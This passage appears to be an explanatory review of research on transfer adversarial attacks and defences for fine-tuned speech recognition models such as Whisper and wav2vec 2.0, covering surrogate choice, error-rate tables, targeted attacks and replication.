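A smoother representation is not necessarily further from a decision boundary. In tests on wav2vec 2.0, one version of the training reduced the movement by 82% and raised accuracy under direct attack by 44 percentage points. Another reduced it by 93% but raised accuracy under attack by only 14 points, the smallest gain of the four versions, and lowered accuracy on clean recordings by 21 points. Presumably it had pushed the classes so close together that even small movements could cross a boundary.

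### The same model against different surrogates

A Polish Whisper Medium model trained only on base-model attacks had an error rate of 22.4% under attacks from the base model, 57.6% under attacks from the defended surrogate, and 65.8% under an attack made directly on it. Testing it only with attacks from the base model would have made it look much safer than it was.

The choice of surrogate reversed the ranking of two defences. Training on base-model attacks gave a lower mean error rate than standard adversarial fine-tuning against those attacks (23% versus 38%), but a higher one against attacks from the defended surrogate (57% versus 45%). The paper doesn't make clear whether the surrogate used against each fine-tuned version had exactly the same training as that version, so some of the differences in the defended-surrogate results may come from the surrogates.

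Two fine-tuned versions of Polish Whisper Medium were about equally easy to fool directly, but one shared far more of the base model's weaknesses. Under direct attack, the error rate was 57.0% after standard adversarial fine-tuning and 57.5% after the full method. Under attacks made on the base model, the rates were 44.0% and 24.2%. This is good evidence that transfer depends on how the target's decision boundaries relate to the base model's, and not just on how sensitive the target is.

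The researchers also tested the full method with surrogates that were increasingly similar to the private model. The closest one had the same starting weights, data and training method, and differed only in its random seed.

| Attack made on | Whisper Medium, Polish | wav2vec 2.0, Polish | Whisper Medium, Portuguese | wav2vec 2.0, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 24.2% | 24.8% | 21.7% | 32.7% |
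| Surrogate trained on other data | 44.1% | 40.7% | 44.7% | 48.9% |
| Surrogate trained on the same data | 48.6% | 45.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% |
| The private model itself | 57.5% | 54.5% | 58.3% | 61.0% |

Attacks from the surrogate with the same data added 75% to 80% as many errors to the clean-speech error rate as a direct attack did. No targeted examples transferred between the independently trained copies of DeepSpeech. A common starting point may well help, but untargeted attacks also transfer much more easily than targeted ones, so comparing the two experiments doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point. Using the same data raised the error rate by 4.4 or 4.5 points in all four columns, which is surprisingly consistent for single training runs.

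A defended surrogate's attacks may also transfer well for reasons other than its resemblance to the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarial examples from adversarially trained models transferred much better than those from ordinary models. To separate the two explanations, one could apply the defence to a different public model and use that as the surrogate. If its attacks worked just as well, the common ancestor would matter less than the adversarial training.

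Averaging over surrogates can obscure how well attacks transfer from the best surrogate for each image. In tests on deepfake detectors, Mamede and colleagues found average transfer rates of 7% and 20% for their two attacks. When they chose the best surrogate and attack for each image, the success rate was 64%, even though they excluded surrogates that shared the target's architecture or were trained on all of the target's manipulated training images. A real attacker wouldn't know in advance which surrogate to choose, so 64% is an upper estimate for that collection of models.

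### Targeted attacks and replication

Nafez and colleagues didn't test whether an attacker could make a fine-tuned model output a chosen sentence. They point out that a guarantee against every wrong transcript would also rule out targeted attacks, but their defence gives no such guarantee. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) says that earlier attacks, which used public encoders to attack models built on them, were also untargeted, and it proposes a targeted version. For similar work on speech, an obvious starting point would be the attacks by Olivier and colleagues between separately pretrained recognizers.

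No independent replication seems to have appeared as of October 2026. The study by Mousavi and colleagues isn't one, because it shares three authors with the preprint and tests classifiers under direct attack. The preprint gives no error bars because repeating the training would have cost too much. Differences of one or two percentage points between versions of the defence could be due to chance, but the rise from 16.4% to 92.6% is far too large for that.

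The code is public, which should make replication easier. It would also help researchers measure the decision boundaries, which the preprint doesn't do. They could save a model at regular intervals during fine-tuning and compare the distances to the boundary across the saved versions. This would show whether the boundary shifts as a whole or develops new bends, and which of these changes makes the base model's attacks fail.
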